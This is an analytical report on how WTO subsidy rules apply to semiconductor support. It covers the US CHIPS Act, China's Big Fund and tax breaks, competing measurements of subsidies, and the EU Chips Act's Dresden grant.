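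The benefit is harder to measure for a start-up than for Intel because the start-up's shares have no market price. If the government pays $245 million for shares that a venture investor would value at $50 million, the benefit is $195 million. If the shares are worth $245 million, there is no benefit.

### Applying the subsidy test

| Support | Financial contribution | Benefit | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
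| Grants | Transfer of money | The whole grant | Yes, the law limits them to the chip industry |
| Loans | Transfer of money | Interest saved | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tax credit | Revenue given up | The whole credit | Yes, only chip and chip-equipment factories qualify |
| Intel shares | Purchase of shares | Probably none | Yes, one company |
| Research awards in return for shares | Transfer of money | The award minus the value of the shares | Yes, officials choose the companies |

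The tax credit is specific even though any company that meets the conditions can claim it. Automatic eligibility keeps a credit from being specific only if the credit is open to many industries, and this one is limited to a single industry.

None of this support appears to be a prohibited subsidy. The Act requires companies to build in the United States, but not to export or to buy American machines or materials. A Dutch lithography machine in an Arizona factory qualifies for the same tax credit as an American one. In this respect, the Act is much less open to challenge than the clean-energy bonus in DS623, which depended on the use of American steel and components.

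The contracts with individual companies could be more open to challenge than the Act itself. In its 2023 call for applications, the Commerce Department said it would consider whether companies committed to using American iron, steel and construction materials. If a contract made that commitment a condition of payment, the grant would be a local content subsidy, which a complainant could challenge without proving harm. The complainant would need to see the contract, though, and the published summaries leave out many of the terms.

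### Does the Act discriminate illegally?

Kim argues that the Act breaches Article I of the GATT, which requires a member to give the products of all other members any advantage that it gives to the products of one. Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers can receive American grants, but Chinese chipmakers cannot. Kim also sees a possible breach of national treatment under Article III, but considers that claim weaker because foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung get money on the same terms as American ones.

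The claim under Article III must overcome an exemption in Article III:8(b), which allows "the payment of subsidies exclusively to domestic producers". In the WTO's *European Communities* (2005), a panel applied this exemption to a dispute over European shipbuilding. The EU had allowed its members to subsidise orders for certain ships at European yards. Korea complained that the aid made buyers prefer European ships and was aimed at Korea alone. The panel ruled that the exemption permits paying domestic producers and not foreign ones. It also rejected the argument that the exemption covers only general programmes for economic development. The CHIPS grants fit the exemption well because they go to companies that produce chips in the United States. A payment to American carmakers for buying American chips would not qualify, because the exemption does not cover subsidies to the users of a product.

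The tax credit fits the exemption less clearly, because the exemption refers to the "payment" of subsidies and its drafters did not want it to excuse lower sales taxes on domestic products. But the CHIPS credit reduces income tax, companies can choose to receive it as cash, and its size depends on investment, not chip sales. A complainant would also have to show that the credit treats imported chips less favourably in some way other than by helping their competitors, because Korea argued unsuccessfully that helping competitors was enough.

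The exemption also weakens the claim under Article I. For rules on sales inside a country, Article I covers only matters that Article III refers to. The shipbuilding panel therefore rejected Korea's Article I claim after finding that the exemption applied.

Kim relies on a 2000 ruling against Canada, which had exempted cars from import duty only when certain manufacturers imported them. The WTO's Appellate Body held that this favoured cars from some countries in practice. But the Canadian exemption applied to imported cars, while the CHIPS Act subsidises production in the United States. TSMC gets no grant for chips it makes in Taiwan, and the chips it makes in Arizona are American products, whoever owns the factory. A Chinese company that wants to build in Arizona is at a disadvantage as an investor, but the GATT protects trade in goods, not investors. Kim's argument is therefore probably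 wrong, and a complaint about the Act would have to depend mainly on proof of harm.

*The US CHIPS Act and Its Impacts on the WTO and China* describes the Act as a countermeasure against foreign subsidies. That purpose could raise a separate problem under WTO rules. The one violation the shipbuilding panel found was that the EU had linked its aid to its WTO case against Korea, and so had sought redress for Korea's conduct on its own instead of through the WTO. The CHIPS Act contains no such link. American officials have often cited Chinese subsidies as a reason for the Act, but this shows a general wish to compete, not an attempt to enforce WTO rules.

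### What proof of harm would take

The two largest disputes about serious prejudice concerned Airbus and Boeing. The United States began the Airbus case on 6 October 2004, according to the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2017), and the EU brought a case about Boeing in return.

European governments had given Airbus "launch aid", loans to develop new aircraft that Airbus repaid from sales of those aircraft. If an aircraft sold badly, Airbus might not have to repay everything, yet the interest was lower than a commercial lender would have charged for this risk. To prove harm, the United States had to show what would have happened without the loans. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 2011 that Airbus could not have launched its aircraft when it did without them, and that Boeing had therefore lost particular orders and market share to Airbus.

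The EU then had to remove the harm, and the two sides disagreed for years about whether it had. They were still arguing about the basic calculation of the benefit. In an appeal that Taiwan's WTO Center has posted, the EU objected to the date the panel had used to choose a commercial interest rate for the A350 loans. In 2019, fifteen years after the case began, arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of trade a year.

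In the Boeing case, the EU challenged research support from NASA and the US Defense Department, among other subsidies. The Appellate Body agreed in 2012 that this research had helped Boeing develop the 787's technology sooner, causing Airbus to lose sales and lower its prices. In 2020, arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate against $4 billion of trade a year. The case matters for the newer CHIPS awards because it shows that a research subsidy can cause serious prejudice through a product that reaches the market many years later.

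A complainant against the CHIPS Act would ask whether a factory would exist, or would exist as early, without the support. Forecasts from the American industry provide some evidence that the Act made a difference. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects the United States to have 14 percent of world chipmaking capacity in 2032, up from 10 percent in 2022, and forecast 8 percent without the Act. But TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, more than two years before the Act became law. It may have expected government help, but it could also have had commercial reasons to build near its American customers.

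Even if the Act led companies to build new factories, the effect on any one competitor may be small. Suppose the factories add 4 percent to the world supply of a standard chip, and each 1 percent lowers the price by 2 percent. The price falls by 8 percent, and a foreign competitor with $5 billion in sales loses about $400 million. But if companies would have built three-quarters of the new capacity anyway, the subsidy caused only a quarter of the loss, or $100 million. The result depends heavily on the estimate of what companies would have built without the subsidy.

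Aircraft are also easier to study than chips. Only Airbus and Boeing made large airliners, so an order that one lost usually went to the other, and a tribunal could examine individual airline purchases. Chip buyers have more suppliers, often keep their contracts secret, and may pay extra for chips made outside Taiwan because they fear a war or an earthquake there. A tribunal would have to separate the effect of those fears from the effect of the subsidy.

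A factory can cause harm before it is in full production. The panel in the Boeing case reported in March 2011, and Boeing did not deliver its first 787 until that September. Airlines had ordered the aircraft years earlier, so Airbus had already lost the sales. Similarly, a foreign chipmaker could lose a long-term contract to an American factory that is still under construction. Intel said in August 2025 that its newest Arizona plant would begin high-volume production later that year, and TSMC's first Arizona factory had started only in late 2024. For most of the other factories, a complainant would need evidence of contracts lost this way or have to claim a threat of serious prejudice.

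China would have trouble providing much of this evidence because its companies do not yet compete with the most advanced chips from TSMC's or Intel's American factories. It would have a better case over the mature chips that go into cars and machinery. Texas Instruments, for example, won $1.6 billion in grants for factories that make such chips, and many Chinese companies sell similar ones.

### The security exception

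If a complainant proved serious prejudice, the United States would probably rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. The article lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations".

It is unclear whether the security exception applies to the SCM Agreement because, like the public morals exception, it refers only to the GATT. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property each contain their own security exception, which suggests that negotiators wrote one where they wanted it. The United States could reply, as it did in DS623, that negotiators never meant to remove the GATT's exceptions. No panel appears to have decided this question for a subsidy. Lee (2025) sees a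 conflict between modern industrial policy and the WTO's subsidy rules, and says the American block on Appellate Body appointments makes it harder to settle.

The United States also argues that only the member that invokes the exception can judge whether it applies. It reads "which it considers necessary" as applying to the whole provision, including the list of situations. A panel first rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory. Kim recounts that the panel refused to treat the exception as "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". It held that a tribunal must decide for itself whether there is a war or other emergency. If there is, the member has wide discretion over what its security requires, as long as it acts in good faith and its measure has a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia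 won because its relations with Ukraine had amounted to such an emergency since 2014.

The United States lost under a similar test in December 2022, when a panel examined its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had argued that excess global steel capacity threatened its security by weakening American producers. The panel held that an emergency must be comparable to a war in its gravity, or at least in its effect on international relations, and that excess capacity did not meet that standard. In a ruling that month on labels for goods from Hong Kong, another panel required "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between countries. The United States blocked both rulings by appealing them.

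The panels' reading of the text is more convincing, because the list would serve little purpose if a government could decide for itself that any situation was on it. The American position still has a practical argument in its favour, since a panel of three trade specialists is poorly placed to decide how close two nuclear powers are to a conflict, and a government that believes its security is at stake is unlikely to obey it.

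Kim expects the CHIPS Act to fail the panels' test, and this seems right for most of its funding. The United States and China have serious military disagreements, above all about Taiwan, but they still trade heavily and maintain diplomatic relations. A shortage of chips, or a fear of one, is mainly an economic problem. The $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave has a better chance, because the provision on military supplies does not require an emergency. Kim found no WTO ruling that interprets that provision. A panel might accept it for chips that the Defense Department orders, but if it also covered a whole factory because some of its chips may end up in weapons, it would cover almost any modern industry.

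### China's protests and investigations

According to Kim, China raised the Act at the WTO in 2023, accusing the United States of double standards, disrupting the global supply chain and "Cold War mentality". This did not start a legal case. China's formal complaint of December 2022 was about American limits on chip exports, and its complaint of March 2024 led to the ruling on clean-energy credits. In response to the export-control complaint, the United States said that the WTO could not review matters of national security.

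China has also used its own trade laws. In January 2025, its commerce ministry said American support under the CHIPS Act had given US companies an unfair advantage, and that Chinese producers of mature chips wanted an investigation. In September 2025, the ministry opened an anti-dumping case on American analogue chips, which handle signals such as sound, temperature and electric current. The companies affected included Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. At the same time, the ministry began an inquiry into whether American chip restrictions discriminated against China. In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

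The ministry had blamed subsidies, but it opened an anti-dumping investigation into whether American companies were selling chips in China below their normal prices. It therefore did not have to prove a subsidy, measure a benefit or set out a method that other countries could then use against Chinese chips.

### Why nobody has sued over the Act

Hufbauer (2024) writes in *Semiconductor subsidies and WTO rules* that governments have subsidised chips heavily since the 1950s and that nobody has challenged these subsidies under the GATT or at the WTO. He expects a "permanent vacuum of subsidy discipline" in chips and similar industries.

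Hufbauer's "never" is wrong, because Korea's support for Hynix was at the centre of three WTO cases, although Korea brought them itself to challenge the duties on its chips. The United States also filed a WTO complaint in 2004 about Chinese tax refunds for chips, and the two countries settled it. A narrower version of Hufbauer's claim is correct, since no WTO ruling has ever ordered a government to withdraw a chip subsidy or remove the harm it caused.

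Governments have good reason not to challenge each other's chip subsidies now, because almost every government with a chip industry to protect has a programme that others could challenge in return. Kim cites an estimate of $380 billion in chip support worldwide, including $55 billion in Korean tax incentives, $26 billion in Japan and $25 billion in India.

The Act also subsidizes foreign companies. Korea and Taiwan have the chipmakers with the most to lose from new American factories, but Taiwan's TSMC and Korea's Samsung are among the largest recipients of American grants. SK Hynix, a Korean company once subject to American duties, had a preliminary agreement by 2024 for $450 million in grants and $500 million in loans. A Korean complaint would therefore challenge subsidies to Korea's own companies.

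The United States had its own reason not to sue China. In a 2021 report, the White House complained that China channelled chip support through investment funds that were hard to challenge under the Appellate Body's definition of a public body. According to Kim, this difficulty helped persuade the Biden administration to respond with its own subsidies. Since 2019, a complainant has also had to expect that a losing government outside the substitute appeal arrangement, such as the United States, would block the ruling.

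These reasons may not last. The Hynix duties followed a collapse in memory prices that left most manufacturers losing money. Chipmakers have much less reason to ask for protection while AI companies are buying all the advanced memory and processors they can get. If demand falls after the new factories open, some companies will have idle plants, and their governments may be more willing to blame foreign subsidies. Those governments would probably turn to countervailing duties again.

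## China's chip funds and tax breaks

The United States has brought one WTO complaint about Chinese support for chips (DS309). It concerned a tax refund, which China agreed to end less than four months later. Since then, much of China's support has come from state investment funds that buy shares in chipmakers. These purchases are harder to challenge because a complainant would have to prove that the funds act for the government and that private investors would have paid less for the shares.

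### The 2004 complaint

China charged 17 percent value-added tax (VAT) on chips but refunded part of it to companies that made their chips in China. According to USTR's *U.S. Files WTO Case Against China Over Discriminatory Taxes* (2004), the refund cut the effective rate to as little as 3 percent, while imported chips were taxed at the full 17 percent. The tax on American chip exports to China, worth $2.02 billion in 2003, was about $344 million. China also gave refunds on chips that Chinese companies had designed but that no factory in China could yet make.

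In its complaint, the United States claimed a breach of national treatment under the GATT, according to USTR's *WTO Dispute Settlement Proceeding Regarding China-Value-Added Tax on Integrated Circuits* (2004). It also objected that the refund for Chinese designs favoured some imports over others and discriminated against foreign design services. The complaint did not rely on the SCM Agreement.

The case was easy to prove. Under the GATT, a member may not tax imported goods more than "like" domestic goods, even by a small amount. The USTR listed six Chinese government documents that set out the refund, so the United States could use published rules to compare the 17 percent and 3 percent rates. It did not have to find a market benchmark or show that any American company had lost a sale.

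China argued that American companies with factories in China received the same refund as Chinese ones. Robert Zoellick, then the US Trade Representative, replied in the *Press Conference Announcing a Resolution to the WTO Dispute* (2004) that national treatment also protects chips made in the United States. Zoellick was right, because the GATT compares goods, not the owners of factories.

China could have given its chipmakers the same money legally. If it had collected the full 17 percent on every chip and paid domestic producers $14 per chip from the budget, the GATT's exemption for subsidies to domestic producers would probably have applied. The United States would then have had to prove harm under the SCM Agreement.

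The United States told China that it would request a panel if they had not reached an agreement by 8 July 2004. The two countries announced an agreement that day. Under the terms in USTR's *U.S. and China Resolve WTO Dispute Regarding China's Tax on Semiconductors* (2004), China immediately stopped approving new products and manufacturers for the refund, and agreed to end it for existing recipients by 1 April 2005. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* records that China complied. Zoellick said that investment attracted by the refund had begun to fall as soon as the United States threatened to go to the WTO.

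China's later tax breaks are mostly harder to challenge at the WTO. Since 2020, a factory that makes chips at 28 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips) can pay no income tax for ten years, starting with its first profitable year. At the ordinary rate of 25 percent, a factory with taxable profits of 2 billion yuan saves 500 million yuan a year. The exemption is a specific subsidy, but it does not tax imported chips more than domestic ones, so a complainant would have to prove harm.

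Global Trade Alert's *China* lists a VAT credit, running from 2023 to 2027, that is closer to the old refund. Chip companies can deduct an extra 15 percent of the VAT they have paid to suppliers, so a company that has paid 100 million yuan can deduct 115 million. A complainant could argue that this again taxes domestic chips less than imports.

### The national fund and its local partners

In June 2014, China's cabinet published a plan for the chip industry that called for a national investment fund. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often known as the Big Fund, began that September and has since raised money twice more.

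| Phase | Capital | In dollars at the time | Finance ministry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | $22 billion | 36% |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | $29 billion | 11% |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | $47 billion | 17% |

Nearly all the other investors are state-owned, including the investment arm of the China Development Bank, the national tobacco company and companies owned by city governments. In the third phase, six large state banks provided a third of the capital.

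The fund usually takes minority stakes. It buys new shares in listed companies, invests in smaller funds, or pays part of the cost of a new factory in return for a share of it. For example, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised the capital of a Shanghai subsidiary to $3.5 billion in 2018. The national fund contributed $947 million for 27 percent, and a Shanghai city fund contributed $800 million for 23 percent. SMIC kept control with 50.1 percent.

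Local governments also give grants, cheap land and other support. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found that about two-thirds or more of China's 31 provinces had adopted chip policies under each of the last three five-year plans. IGCC's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, from a University of California institute, attributes this to the way China promotes officials, who compete on the economic results of their own area. Local governments therefore support every part of the chip industry, and uncompetitive companies expand and push prices down. For a complainant, this means many separate programmes to document. (China's vouchers for computing time and discounts on electricity for AI data centres are separate again.)

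### Is the fund a public body?

Under the WTO Appellate Body's 2011 test, a public body must have governmental authority, and state ownership alone does not prove this. The evidence about the fund goes well beyond ownership, because the cabinet called for its creation to carry out an industrial plan. The finance ministry has also been the largest shareholder in every phase. China could reply that the fund is a company whose professional managers seek profitable investments and sell shares after they rise in value, as a private fund would. A complainant would want records of how the managers chose their investments, but China is unlikely to provide them.

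On the public evidence, a complainant would have a better case than the EU has against private Chinese battery makers. Even if the fund is not a public body, the complainant could argue that the finance ministry's 60 billion yuan in the third phase was a government payment into a "funding mechanism", which Article 1 also covers. But WTO tribunals have said little about what that phrase means, and the complainant would still have to show that the money gave chipmakers a benefit.

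Benefit may be harder to prove. As with the US government's Intel shares, the fund confers no benefit if it pays the market price, even if its purpose is political. But a new factory has no share price to compare with. In the Shanghai example, both outside investors were state funds, so the price they accepted does not show what a private investor would have paid. China could point to SMIC's 2020 stock market listing, which raised about 53 billion yuan, some of it from foreign investors. But those investors bought after the state had taken on much of the early risk.

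### Estimating below-market returns on equity

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has estimated the value of government shareholdings from companies' profits. It first calculates the return that a private investor would require for the risk:

required return = *r* + β × *m*

Here *r* is the return on a safe bond, *m* is the extra return investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly shares in the industry move with the market. If safe bonds pay 3 percent, *m* is 5 percentage points and β is 1.4, the required return is 10 percent. Suppose a state fund has 10 billion yuan in a chipmaker that earns 2 percent. The shortfall is 8 percentage points, so the estimated support is 800 million yuan for that year.

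Goldberg and colleagues object to comparing returns one year at a time, because a chip factory costs a great deal before it earns anything. If 10 billion yuan invested in a factory returns nothing for three years and then 2.2 billion a year for ten years, the investor earns slightly more than 10 percent a year overall. The annual calculation would still count 1 billion yuan of support in each of the first three years. The OECD's defence is that it looks for persistently low returns. OECD (2022) refers to state-backed companies whose returns are "consistently below what private investors would demand".

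Goldberg and colleagues also argue that a fund should be judged on its whole portfolio, because one large success can pay for many failures. Private venture capital works this way. Their argument is a good reason not to treat every loss as a subsidy, but it does not show that the Chinese fund's successes have covered its losses.

The estimate also uses a different standard from the SCM Agreement. Article 14 compares the decision to invest with private investors' usual practice, so the result depends on what the fund knew when it bought the shares. A poor return afterwards doesn't prove that the decision departed from that practice, since private investors lose money on chips too. Continued investment in the same company after years of poor results would be better evidence.

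### Three measurements of Chinese support

The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019) estimates that 21 semiconductor companies, with about two-thirds of the industry's worldwide revenue, received more than $50 billion in government support from 2014 to 2018. The OECD took figures for grants and tax breaks from company accounts and estimated the benefit of cheap loans and low-return shareholdings. All 21 companies received support for research or investment, but below-market finance was concentrated in China. TechNode (2019) notes that Samsung and Intel received about as much support as some Chinese companies, but much less relative to their revenue.

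The OECD's newer database (OECD 2026) covers 525 industrial companies in 15 sectors from 2005 to 2024. Chinese companies received three to eight times as much support relative to their size as companies in OECD countries, depending on the region. *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank, puts support for Chinese chipmakers at more than 8 percent of sales in recent years. The database counts grants, income tax breaks and cheap loans but not shareholdings, so it leaves out the national fund's main form of support.

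Goldberg and colleagues instead counted the support that governments had announced. They used software to identify industrial policies in an international database, checked by hand which ones concerned chips, and added up the budgets of those policies for 2010 to 2022. China's total came to $42 for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, compared with $51 in Korea. They conclude that China is not an outlier given the size of its market.

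The results differ partly because the OECD divides support by company revenue, while Goldberg and colleagues divide it by GDP. The table shows the effect, using invented figures for support and revenue and the average GDP figures from their study.

| | China | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Support for chipmakers in one year | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Chipmakers' revenue | $50 billion | $150 billion |
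| Support as a share of revenue | 10% | 3.3% |
| GDP | $12 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Support per $1,000 of GDP | $0.42 | $3.33 |

Comparing subsidies with revenue is more useful in a trade dispute, because it indicates how far a subsidy could lower the price of each chip. Comparing them with GDP shows what share of its resources a country devotes to the industry.

The studies also measure support differently. If a government buys $1 billion of shares at a fair price, the OECD counts no support, while Goldberg and colleagues count $1 billion. They also count money when a government announces it, even if companies receive it years later or never claim it. Most of their Korean total comes from one 2021 package, which they value at $72 billion.

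The Chinese total is even less certain. At $42 per $1,000 of GDP, it comes to about $500 billion, of which the national fund accounts for $47 billion. Goldberg and colleagues date the $47 billion to 2014, but it matches the fund's first two phases combined. Almost all the rest is provincial spending as estimated by JW Insights, a Chinese market research company. Goldberg and colleagues warn that they do not know how the company calculated its estimate or whether it double-counts some of the national fund's money. Without the provincial estimate, China's figure falls from $42 to about $4 per $1,000 of GDP.

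The conclusion also depends on using Korea as the comparison. The US CHIPS Act provides $39 billion for factories, about $2 per $1,000 of American GDP over the same period. If the provincial estimate is roughly right, China's support looks ordinary next to Korea's but large next to American grants.

Goldberg and colleagues checked their result with a second method that needs no information about policies. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019 in which chip designers reported what they had paid factories for finished wafers. From these prices they estimated the cost of producing one more wafer:

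*c* = *ν* × *φ* × *ρ* × *z*^β × *w*^κ × *H*^γ

The factors *φ* and *ρ* stand for the technology and the date, *z* for quality, *w* for wages and *H* for experience. The remaining factor, *ν*, is the cost difference between countries that the rest of the model doesn't explain, which Goldberg and colleagues interpret as a subsidy. It lowers costs relative to Taiwan's by 6.8 percent in Japan, 6.6 percent in Korea, 6.3 percent in China and 4.3 percent in the United States.

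These figures support the view that China is not exceptional, but they leave out much of what the national fund does. When the fund buys shares to finance a factory, it lowers the owner's cost of building the factory but not the cost of making one more wafer. The data also exclude memory chips, end in 2019, and average the years before the fund existed with those after. The figures also count any unmeasured advantage, such as better management, as a subsidy.

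The model also complicates any claim of harm. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that costs fall by 22 percent each time a factory's experience doubles, and that some of what it learns spreads to factories in other countries. A Chinese subsidy could therefore take sales from a foreign chipmaker but also lower that chipmaker's costs. Its costs probably wouldn't fall if export controls or company secrecy stopped the knowledge from spreading.

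### The dispute over cheap loans

Zhu and Guo (2026), two economists at a Chinese think tank, dispute the OECD's 2026 results in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They say that loans account for two-thirds of the Chinese subsidies the OECD found. According to them, the OECD treats China's loan prime rate as the rate for the safest borrowers and adds a premium for risk. They point out that 48.8 percent of Chinese loans in March 2026 had interest rates below the prime rate, so the prime rate is closer to an average. If so, the OECD's benchmark is too high and exaggerates the subsidy.

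This objection is serious and also affects the EU's case on electric cars, where the European Commission relied on the prime rate. But the objection does not show what a market rate would be, because if state banks lend too cheaply to many borrowers, the average rate is too low as well.

Zhu and Guo add that without the loans, Chinese companies would have received no more support than companies elsewhere. BOFIT's figures for 2024 are only partly consistent with this. Grants and tax breaks alone came to 1.4 percent of Chinese companies' sales, compared with total support of 1.2 percent in North America and about 0.5 percent in Europe.

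Zhu and Guo also examined more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and found that newer industries, including chips, rely more on selling shares than on borrowing. They treat this as a sign of market financing, but the inference is weak for chips because the national and local funds buy some of those shares. SMIC has become less dependent on direct subsidies, which by their figures fell from nearly 5 percent of its revenue in 2018 to 2.3 percent in 2025.

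### Why countervailing duties fit chips badly

Even if a government could measure Chinese chip subsidies exactly, it would have trouble offsetting them at the border. Most chips reach their final buyers inside other goods, which a countervailing duty on chips does not cover. In 2024, the US Commerce Department found that about two-thirds of American products with chips contained older-generation Chinese chips, and that half the companies did not know where their chips came from.

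Suppose an imported washing machine costs $600 and contains $6 of Chinese chips, and the subsidy is worth 20 percent of the chips' value. The subsidy in the machine is $1.20, or 0.2 percent of its price. That is below the 1 percent minimum for a duty, so a case against the machine would fail even with perfect evidence. Chipmakers also could not normally apply for the duty, because the domestic industry would be washing machine makers. If the machine came from Thailand, investigators would also have to treat a Chinese subsidy as support for a Thai product, which is legally contested.

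A duty on the chips alone could make the problem worse. An American appliance maker would pay more for Chinese chips, while its foreign competitors could use the same chips at the old price and export their appliances to the United States.

### American tariffs without a subsidy case

The United States has turned instead to Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets the USTR impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. The USTR doesn't have to calculate a subsidy or prove injury under the SCM Agreement.

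In December 2024, the USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into China's older-generation chips, which go into cars, appliances and machinery. A year later, it decided that China's efforts to dominate the industry justified a tariff, but set the rate at zero until June 2027. It promised to announce the later rate at least 30 days in advance. Chinese chips already faced a 50 percent tariff from an earlier Section 301 case. Presidents Trump and Xi had recently agreed to a trade truce, and the delay let the United States keep the threat of a new tariff without breaking the truce. Like a countervailing duty, the planned tariff would apply to imported chips but not to chips inside other imported goods.

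The United States has since broadened the issue from chips to manufacturing in general. In October 2026, it and 14 partners pledged to address excess production and capacity in important industries, including electric cars and chips, according to Law360's *US, 14 Allies Pledge Coordination On EV, Chip Overproduction*. The United States was investigating some of these partners for excess production at the time.

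On 25 November 2026, the United States proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including 20 percent on China. They could take effect as early as January, after public comment (AFP, *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China*, 2026). Chips are exempt because they already face tariffs under Section 232, an American law on imports and national security. The United States had named chips and cars as Korea's main examples of overproduction, yet it exempted both (안, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, 2026). The proposal also exempts IT equipment, which contains many of the chips that a tariff on chips alone would miss.

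### China's reply on overcapacity

WTO members argued about overcapacity at the subsidies committee on 30 April 2026, Kanth reports for the Third World Network. The United States and the EU blamed it on Chinese subsidies and other state intervention, and the United Kingdom said the SCM Agreement could no longer deal with the problem.

China replied that overcapacity has no clear definition, that its link to subsidies is even less clear, and that the subject is outside the committee's remit. China had allowed it onto the agenda in 2017 but said this set no precedent. It also argued that its manufacturing sector is too large for any government to sustain with subsidies, and credited the sector's success to innovation and economies of scale. It noted that a WTO panel had already ruled against American tariffs under Section 301. That ruling never became binding, because the United States appealed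 it to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case.

China is right that the SCM Agreement does not limit how much a country may produce. Its objection to discussing the subject is weaker, because Article 24 lets members consult the committee on any matter relating to the agreement's operation or objectives. Its argument about size also proves little, because a subsidy can lower an industry's prices without sustaining the whole industry. The OECD links subsidies to 60 percent of the market share that expanding Chinese companies gained. But that figure covers many industries over two decades, so it could not prove harm from a particular chip.

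China's point about definitions has some merit for chips, because demand changes faster than companies can build factories. A factory that runs at half capacity in a slump may be running at full capacity two years later.

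## The European Chips Act and its proposed successor

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, is the EU's main law on support for chip production. Most of the money for factories comes from national budgets, and member states need the European Commission's approval before paying it. In June 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, whose conditions on suppliers and public purchasing raise new questions under WTO rules.

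### Two separate checks on one grant

The EU's treaties prohibit state aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member states, with some exceptions. One of these, Article 107(3)(c) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets the Commission approve aid that develops an economic activity without doing too much damage to trade within the EU. A government must notify the Commission of the aid and wait for a decision. If the government pays early and the Commission then rejects the aid, the government must recover the money with interest. This is much stricter than the SCM Agreement, under which other countries complain afterwards and the company usually keeps what it has received.

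A grant that the Commission has approved could still violate WTO rules. State aid control exists mainly to stop EU countries from outbidding each other, so the Commission looks at how a German grant affects competitors elsewhere in the EU, while a WTO panel would look at how it affects producers in other WTO members. Because Germany and the EU are both WTO members, China could bring a complaint against either or both.

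### What "first-of-a-kind" means

The EU's ordinary aid rules mainly cover research, smaller companies and investment in poorer regions, so they did not suit a grant of several billion euros for a commercial chip factory. In February 2022, the Commission said it would assess such grants case by case, directly under Article 107(3)(c), if the factory was the first of its kind in Europe. Aid could cover up to 100 percent of a project's funding gap, which is the amount needed to make the investment worthwhile.

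This policy statement loosened the check before the Chips Act took effect. The Commission approved Italian aid for the chipmaker STMicroelectronics in October 2022 and €2.9 billion in French aid for STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries in April 2023. The Act later defined first-of-a-kind facilities in law and gave them faster permits in return for certain duties.

A facility qualifies as first of a kind if its product or production process includes an innovation that Europe does not yet have in substance, even if it exists elsewhere. TSMC's planned factory in Dresden will make chips at 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres, and TSMC has sold 28-nanometre chips since 2011. The Commission accepted the factory as first of a kind because no European plant open to all customers offered the same combination of features.

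### The Dresden grant

In August 2024, the Commission approved €5 billion in German aid for the Dresden factory, which TSMC is building with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024) puts the factory's planned output at 480,000 wafers a year, with full capacity by 2029. Digital Watch's *European Commission approves €5 billion state aid for new microchip plant* gives a total cost of €10 billion, so Germany is paying about half. By comparison, TSMC's original three factories in Arizona could receive at most 35 percent of their cost from their grant and the tax credit at its old rate.

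The Commission found that the aid did not exceed the funding gap, but its announcement did not include the calculation. In simplified form, the gap is the cost of the investment minus the present value of what the factory will earn:

gap = *I* − [*C*₁ ÷ (1 + *r*) + *C*₂ ÷ (1 + *r*)² + … + *C*ₙ ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ]

Here *I* is the cost of the factory, *C* is the cash it earns each year, *r* is the return that investors require and *n* is the factory's life in years. Suppose a factory costs €10 billion and will earn €800 million a year for ten years, and investors require 10 percent. The earnings are worth €4.9 billion today, which leaves a gap of €5.1 billion. If the factory will actually earn €1 billion a year, the gap is only €3.9 billion. A company that understates its expected earnings by €200 million a year can therefore justify another €1.2 billion in aid.

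TSMC and its partners agreed to share profits above the forecast with Germany, which partly protects taxpayers if the forecast is too low. If Germany received half of the extra €200 million a year in the example, it would recover about €600 million in present value. The company would still gain from a low forecast, but less than it would without profit sharing.

The partners also accepted priority orders, which allow the EU to require the factory to make chips for hospitals, energy suppliers and other critical users first during a serious chip shortage.

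### How the conditions would fare at the WTO

| Condition or finding | Likely effect in a case under the SCM Agreement |
|---|---|
| Germany shares unexpected profits | Helps the EU, because it can reduce the net benefit |
| The factory takes orders from any customer | Helps slightly, because the grant does not depend on who buys the chips |
| Priority orders in a shortage | Little effect on the subsidy claim |
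| Investment in European research and training | Little effect, because a government may pay for activity at home |
| Special access for small companies and European universities | Could pass some of the subsidy on to chip users |
| The partners would not build the factory without aid | Hurts the EU, because it supports the complainant's account of what would have happened otherwise |

None of these conditions makes the grant a prohibited subsidy. Priority orders could delay deliveries to foreign customers, who might call this an export restriction, but the GATT allows temporary restrictions to relieve critical shortages of essential products.

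The Commission's finding that the Dresden investment depended on aid could help a complainant challenge the EU at the WTO. A complainant against the American CHIPS Act would struggle to show that the factories depended on the subsidy. A well-targeted subsidy is therefore easier to challenge than a wasteful one that pays for factories companies would have built anyway.

The complainant would still have to prove lost sales or lower prices. The Dresden factory's 40,000 wafers a month are too few to move world prices much, so lost sales on particular contracts would probably be better evidence. Bosch, Infineon and NXP are owners and likely customers, and a foreign chipmaker could try to show they had moved orders to Dresden. The EU could reply that TSMC would otherwise have made the same chips in Asia and won the orders anyway.

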